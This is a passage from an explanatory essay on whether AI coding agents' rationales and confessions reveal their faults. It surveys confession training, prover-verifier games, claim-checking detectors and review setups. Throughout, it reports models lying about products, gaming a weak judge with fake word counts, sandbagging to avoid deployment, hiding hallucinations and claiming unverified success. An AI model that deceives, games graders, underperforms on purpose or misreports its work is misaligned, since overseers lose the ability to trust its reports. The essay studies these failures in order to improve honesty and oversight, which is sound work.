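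So Wen and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to what ordinary training does. The experiment may not even show what happens when the model can't find the right answer and the grader can't recognize it. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again but kept their newer model and other changes, the model learned little, and its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that a reward can stop a model from reporting facts it has been given. The researchers tested a shopping assistant built on Llama 3 8B, a small model, before and after training it to satisfy users. The user wanted a product with a particular feature. When the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product lacked that feature, the assistant claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9%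 afterward. When the information was missing, the figures were 20.9% and 84.5%.

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mainly made the model indifferent to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. Rewards therefore seem to cause some of the rationalization, but not all of it, because the model made some false claims even before this training.

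### Paying for the admission separately

Manas Joglekar and others at OpenAI tried the opposite approach and rewarded a model for admitting faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method. After the model has answered a request, a further instruction asks it for a second output, called a confession, with three parts:

- every instruction, constraint and goal, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
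- an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls

A judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score trains only the confession, so admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions in 25% of cases and kept these separate from the examples used to train the answers.

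The judge can make mistakes, so the model might learn to fool it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hard programming task, where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model learns to use the trick because it earns reward more often.

Now the model is asked to confess. If it denies using the trick, it might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But if it admits the trick and points to the line that made the tests pass, the judge only has to check that line. If the judge accepts this admission 90% of the time, admitting earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for denying.

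The two rewards must be separate. Suppose the trick worked and the answer has earned a reward of 1. The model then averages a total of 1.9 if it confesses and 1.5 if it denies everything. If it lost the answer's reward by confessing, it would average only 0.9 and would do better to deny everything. An ordinary work report is closer to this second arrangement, because a grader who reads that the job is unfinished will probably give it a lower score.

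OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length. The judge scored the answers higher as they got worse. During the same training, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

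This experiment is strong evidence that a model can explain finished work without defending it. Training had taught the model to cheat, but after giving its answer, it reported the cheating when it was rewarded for doing so. But a confession is closer to self-critique than to a rationale, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained to confess would also write honest rationales.

### What the 4.4% figure means

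OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior, such as making up facts or cheating. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. A model that misbehaved in 10% of cases and confessed to half of them would score 5%, as would one that misbehaved in 50% of cases and confessed to 90% of them.

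The share of misbehavior that the model confessed to is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a report conceals a fault. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that this share was at least half in 11 of the 12 evaluations, which leaves room for many missed faults. It also gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination, in which a model makes up facts:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
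|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Made nothing up | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures imply that the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. However, they add up to only 95.3% of cases, and if the remaining 4.7% were all unconfessed hallucinations, the confession rate would be about 84%. Either way, the model was much more open than the agents in OverclaimBench that left files unread, though the tasks were very different.

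The model also confessed to making something up in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't. An agent that acted on these false confessions could break finished code that was correct.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it became much more likely to say that this had made it fail a requirement, where previously it had more often said it wasn't sure. Training made little difference to its confessions when it had behaved well.

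The model seemed to get worse on one test, in which it was told that a score above 50% would stop its developers from deploying it. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. A reviewer would have learned what was wrong with the answers but not why the model gave them.

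### Faults the model doesn't know about

A more serious limit for finished work is that a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake.

The model that mislabeled its sentences knew about its shortcut, since it had reasoned before answering that exact counts were hard and that it "should approximate". The agent in the database case apparently believed that its calls had created the tables. If asked for a confession, it would probably have listed the missing tables as a problem and marked the problem as fixed, so it could have been honest and still left the user with a broken program.

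Suppose an agent submits 100 faulty changes. In 20 of them, it knows that it skipped something, and in the other 80 it made a mistake it hasn't noticed. Before confession training, it admits 6 of the known faults and flags 4 of the unnoticed ones out of general caution. If training raises the first number to 19 and leaves the second at 4, the agent reports 23 faults instead of 10. That is an improvement, but 77 faults remain unreported, and the agent is unaware of 76 of them.

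In confession training, the judge doesn't need to know whether the answer met each requirement, so developers can use the method on many kinds of task. It works because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent lie. But when a model sincerely believes a false statement, repeating it is easy, and a judge that misses the error will reward the model for it. Confession training isn't designed to fix this problem.

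*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a model can contain information about its errors that it can't use when assessing its own work. Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar with a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity. On one set of logic puzzles, training had taught the model to bluff almost every time, but the probe could still identify the true answer. A better reward might train such a model to report what it already represents.

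However, probes don't always find such information. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on their own models' faulty programs. Those models may have contained no information that their programs were wrong, or the probe may have measured the wrong signal.

A confession's list of uncertainties could help readers find some hidden errors. An agent may not detect that its routine discards every command, but it can still report that it never opened the routine after editing it. A reader would then know where to look. A confession prompt could also require the agent to list any files it hadn't opened, which might expose gaps like those in OverclaimBench. However, OpenAI's accounts of confessions include no test of this on long coding jobs.

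Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly when asked to confess but leave out what nobody thought to ask about. They also had a second model check confessions for signs that a hint or bias had influenced the first model. In many tests, the second model did worse with the confession than with the first model's written reasoning.

They suggest that a model's confession may be more accurate than an outside reader's assessment, because the model still has access to its internal activity from writing the answer. They hadn't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own work than about another model's. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest a possible drawback, since models judged their patches less accurately in the conversation where they had written them.

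Developers could also undermine the method by punishing models for what they admit. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that training away confessed misbehavior would favor models that behave well, but also models that misbehave and hide it. A company that wants honest reports of agents' mistakes therefore has to avoid simply penalizing agents during training for what they report.

### Training arguments that others can check

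Developers can also reward a model for making its errors easier for others to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large "prover" model wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" model estimated whether they were correct.

The prover earned a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions. Tricks that had worked before became less likely to work again, so the prover had to find subtler ones.

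People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as the rounds went on. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for them to judge, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't guarantee that readers can follow its reasoning. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024), a model trained this way solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions produced after less training.

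The prover, trained to produce checkable solutions, gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model.

Kim and Lee avoided this loss by splitting the job between two models. One learned to solve the problems, and a second, the "translator", learned to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3% right, although it may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

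Like an agent writing a rationale, the translator starts with a finished answer. It kept that answer 99.8% of the time, so it almost never corrected a mistake. Any benefit has to come from a reader spotting the error in the clearer version, as the third view of rationales would predict.

This training would be harder to apply to software, because it needs problems with known answers. Farrag found that labels for code can be wrong even after an audit, and a prover trained on wrong labels would earn rewards for arguing convincingly that faulty code was correct.

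## The case for checking a rationale claim by claim

On the third view of rationales, an agent can help in the same way as Kim and Lee's translator, by making finished work easier for someone else to check. The agent only has to make claims that evidence can refute, so that someone else can find the false ones. It doesn't have to be sincere or learn anything from writing the rationale.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, trace this idea to proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that a machine can check, so nobody has to trust the program's author. A rationale in ordinary English is much weaker than a proof, but a false claim in it can be just as easy to expose. An agent might write that a routine creates some tables when it doesn't, either to look successful or by honest mistake, and in both cases anyone who reads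 the routine can refute the claim.

### The database case in three claims

In the database case, the agent wrote that its new calls ensure the tables exist before the indexers query them. That conclusion depends on a chain of claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added calls to the initialization routine. | The edited file | True |
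| The routine runs the SQL that creates the tables. | The routine's code, or a log of the commands it sends to the database | False, because it discards every chunk of SQL |
| The tables exist when the server starts. | A list of the database's tables after a restart | False, because the missing-table errors came back |

The agent stated the first and last of these claims but not the one that connects them. A reader who checked only the stated claims would have confirmed the edit, but would have had to restart the server, as the user did, to learn that the change had failed. Reading the routine would also have shown why it failed.

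Besides checking each sentence of a rationale, a checker has to identify what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, or make the agent state it.

### Comparing a report with its records

Yang and colleagues automated part of this work with FaithDetector, the unfaithful-claim detector mentioned earlier. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a work report and the part of the trajectory that came before it. The model picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and gives a verdict with evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim the researchers had found in other reports, such as crediting a real test result to the wrong version of the code.

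They compared it with a plain request to the same model: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could search the same trajectory in both cases. The published percentages imply the counts in the first two rows:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
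| Recall of unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines recall (how many of the unfaithful claims a method flags) and precision (how many of its flags are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a method can't score well by flagging everything or only the most obvious case. FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Recall, here the share of unfaithful claims caught, matters more to a user worried about hidden errors. The plain request missed 195 of the 484 unfaithful claims, and FaithDetector missed 63.

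In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the plain request revealed nothing clearly wrong.

These results come from the detector's makers, and Yang and colleagues warn that the human labels and the scoring may share some of its errors. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking each claim separately, because FaithDetector also had the list of known patterns.

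As with faulty code, false alarms matter more when unfaithful claims are rarer. About a fifth of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If only 20 in 1,000 were, FaithDetector, at the same error rates, would flag about 17 of those 20 and about 22 of the 980 faithful claims, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

### Evidence from running the code

FaithDetector reads records but doesn't run anything, so it can't supply a test that the agent never ran. Jin and Chen designed a filter that does run code, to correct the models in their study that rejected so many sound programs. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o. It then decides as follows:

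- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the program.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also accepts the program.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. The rejection stands if that settles nothing.

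The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose by two percentage points or less on each benchmark.

However, the filter used the benchmark's hidden tests, which someone reviewing a new change wouldn't have. Farrag reran it on newer models' reviews to see whether this mattered. With the hidden tests, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, cutting the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. The rate also fell to 8.6% when the filter used only the examples printed in each task's description.

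The filter could work without the hidden tests because most of its reversals didn't depend on them. In 39 of the 62 reversals, the original and the fix gave the same output on every generated input, which a reviewer can check without knowing the right answer. The result may not extend far beyond these short functions, though, and for the MBPP tasks the printed examples and the hidden tests were identical.

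In another 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct original program gave different outputs on some input. Farrag checked these against the task descriptions, which supported the fix's output in 57 cases and the original's in only 2. The rest were unclear or used inputs that the task didn't allow. For many of the vague objections, then, running both versions found a specific input on which the original failed.

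Showing a reviewer test results alone had a much smaller effect. When Farrag gave the models the results of running the printed examples, false rejection fell by 1.5 points on the audited labels. On the corrected labels, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. A passing example is evidence about that example, but the reviewer's objection may concern something else.

Guo and colleagues tested which kinds of evidence help reviewers judge real patches. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in Python projects, of which 101 were faulty. They distinguish an agent's own testimony, evidence that someone has organized but not checked, and evidence backed by an independent check. Organizing the evidence mostly made reviewers more suspicious. With organized evidence, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches in one set but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

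When the researchers also gave the six reviewing models the results of the projects' official tests, five of them caught more faults and rejected fewer good patches. Two judged all 122 patches in the main test correctly. But the official tests had determined which patches counted as faulty, so this shows only that models can use a decisive check if they get one.

The version that a developer could use in practice relied on automatic code analysis and newly written tests. Guo and colleagues kept a new test only if it failed on the unpatched code, since a test that already passed can't show that the patch did anything. This version caught 76% of the faulty patches but rejected 66% of the good ones. Most of the false rejections came when the checks were inconclusive and the verdict depended on the reviewing model alone.

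These results support the third view's central claim that a rationale is about as useful as the checks available for it. They also show that good checks are scarce, but an agent can help by supplying them. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, a programmer's advice to colleagues, Willison (2025) asks for the commands that demonstrate a change and their output, along with an automated test that fails if someone undoes the change. In the database case, a test that started the server with an empty database and checked for the tables would have been enough.

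### Readers in a fresh context

Developers increasingly have a model check the work in a fresh context, partly to avoid the self-attribution bias that inflated models' ratings of their own faulty patches. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a procedure in which the user keeps the finished work, discards the conversation and starts a new session. A model in that session then checks whether the work is accurate, consistent, complete and suited to its purpose, and whether it could be misread.

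Reviewing work in a fresh context seems to help only a little, if at all. The original test used 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found an F1 of 28.6% for review in a fresh context and 27.1% for review in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also describes a follow-up in which a second round of review raised the number of false positives by 62%.

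The makers of several newer systems report their own results. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 programming problems, both alone and when a separate reviewer checked its code once. It solved 87% when a third agent, the critic, challenged the review before the first agent edited the code, in a cycle that could repeat. Some of that gain may have come from the extra rounds.

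The same arrangement did worse than a single reviewer at commenting on real pull requests. In one case, the critic raised a genuine bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill then required the critic to say whether it had code to support each disagreement, and the reviewer to answer unsupported concerns by citing code. The arrangement's F1 score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, compared with 0.495 for the single reviewer. They tested this change on the same 100 pull requests where they had found the problem, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

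On 500 real software problems, the full system solved 75.2% and the agent alone solved 71.6%, but the system used about 4.5 times as many tokens. The system also sometimes did harm. In one task, the reviewer raised a question about a user calling a certain function separately, which had nothing to do with the request. The critic did not reject the question, the agent rewrote code that had been fine, and the patch failed.

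*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba and two universities, uses a fresh model to check the reviewer's comments. This model is given only the edited lines and tries to disprove each comment. It can delete comments but not add any, and it keeps those it can't disprove, since the reviewer may have had evidence from elsewhere in the project. With Claude Opus 4.6, 33.9% of OpenCodeReview's comments matched ones that experts had verified, compared with 7.2% for Claude Code's built-in review, but OpenCodeReview found fewer of the experts' points (20.0% against 28.9%). The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what the extra check contributed.

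In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026), GA technologies reports figures from daily use of Kleene, a code review tool it built for its own developers to run before they open a pull request. Kleene starts its reviewers without the history of the conversation. In 65 days they drafted 13,287 comments, and Kleene withheld 5,590 of them. Of the remaining comments, 885 cited one of the company's own review rules, and 190 of those had a code change recorded against them. The paper doesn't compare these reviewers with ones that kept the history, and a recorded change doesn't prove there was a bug.

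A fresh context removes one source of bias but gives the reader no new evidence about the code. The more promising results come from systems that require someone to produce evidence for a claim before it is accepted.

None of these studies tested whether the fresh reader should see the agent's rationale. The rationale shows the reader which claims to test, but it could also distract them from what it leaves out. A sensible approach would be for the reader to compare the change with the request before opening the rationale.

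### What to ask for

A user can ask an agent to defend its change or to say how the change is most likely to be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested similar requests on people. Two hundred volunteers answered questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. For half of the questions, after choosing an answer and before giving the probability, one group wrote the best reason for their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

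People are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers they call 80% likely are correct. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, but writing a reason for it made no difference. This suggests that people already think of supporting reasons when they judge how sure they are. Writing one of each did not significantly improve calibration either. People who wrote both often used the objection just to qualify the supporting reason instead of raising a separate doubt.

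Rationales often argue for a change and end with a short paragraph on risks. If agents behave like the volunteers in Koriat and colleagues' study, the risks they list will be minor reservations about the case they have just made. Asking them separately for the most likely fault may work better.

People found it harder to write reasons against an answer than reasons for it. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in the "against" group because they had written only or mostly reasons in favor. Confidence became more realistic, but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

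Agents show a similar pattern. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated whether a finished coding task had succeeded. Under the standard prompt, they noted good features of the work and rarely tried to prove it wrong. When they were instead told to "actively search for bugs and failure modes" first, the average gap between their stated confidence and the actual success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model.

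The agents improved less at telling successes from failures. AUROC, where 0.5 equals random guessing, stayed at about 0.55 for the GPT model and rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for the Claude model. The agents also took nearly twice as many steps under the bug-hunting prompt, so extra effort may explain some of the gain.

In the database case, asking "Why is this change right?" invites the agent to repeat the sentence it wrote. Asking "What is the likeliest reason the tables would still be missing after a restart, and what would show it?" directs the agent to the routine. But this question also suggests that something is wrong, and Jin and Chen's prompts asking for explanations and fixes made models reject more correct code. It therefore seems safer to ask for the suspected fault and a test for it, and to forbid any edit until the test fails. Nobody seems to have compared these requests on agents'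 finished work.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a claim of success should include the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and anything still unverified. For the plugin that started with a mock client but then hung for the user, the agent could have reported the successful test and added that "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then do well by claiming almost nothing. They haven't tested how any of this affects readers' decisions.

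A limit on length makes these details harder to include. An agent with room for two sentences will probably give the edit and the conclusion, as the agent in the database case did. It will leave out what a checker needs most: the steps between the two, the conditions under which it tested the change, and what it didn't check. Koriat and colleagues' results also give some support for longer rationales. Calibration improved more in an earlier experiment, where people listed every reason they could find for and against both answers, than when they wrote a single reason against their choice. But people in the earlier experiment also listed their reasons before choosing, which may account for some of the difference.

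More text isn't always better, though. None of Guo and colleagues' six reviewers did best with the full trajectory, and one caught only 17% of omissions when reading it. A user who wants a short rationale could ask for one line per claim, with a link to the test output or lines of code behind it. If there is room for only one claim, the most useful is the one that the conclusion depends on and the agent has checked least.

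### When every claim checks out

Sometimes there is no record to check. Yang and colleagues couldn't restore the original systems from the transcripts to find out what had happened. A record can also be genuine but describe something other than what the agent claimed. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but its output showed an older version of the code, and the new version hadn't started.

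A passing test may not cover the requirement. In one problem that Guo and colleagues used, an agent had to make a check in Django, a web framework, refuse any value other than true or false. The agent added a condition that looked right and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still let 1 through. The agent wrote both the code and the test, so it could easily overlook the same case in each. It could still accurately write in its rationale that it had added the condition and tested it.

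Omissions are a bigger problem for claim-by-claim checking, because a reader can't check a claim that isn't there. Of the 101 faulty patches in that collection, 76 left out something the task required. A small model that saw only the edits accepted all nine omissions in one set. The hard part is finding what is missing, since reviewers did very well when told what it might be. On 15 patches where the researchers had deliberately removed a piece of logic, the same small model caught 7% before the missing item was named and all of them afterward.

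A checker can reduce the risk by starting from the request instead of the rationale. It lists everything the user asked for, much as OpenAI's confession prompt does, and looks for evidence on each point. For the database task, the list would include "the tables exist after a restart" even if the agent had not mentioned it.

Checking a rationale claim by claim only works if the checker understands the request. One user in Yang and colleagues' collection wanted a card on the screen to show the reason for an error. The agent changed a list on the settings page instead and said it had changed the card. A checker could refute that claim by finding the code for the card. But if the agent had misread the request and written that the settings list now shows the reason for the error, the claim would have been true, the trajectory would have supported it, and the tests could have passed. A reader who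 had only the work, as in *Cross-Context Review*, could not have seen the problem.

An agent can make a misread request easier to catch by beginning its rationale with one sentence saying how it understood the request. "You asked for the error reason to appear in the settings list" is a claim about the user's intention, so no test or log can verify it, but the user could have seen at once that it was wrong.
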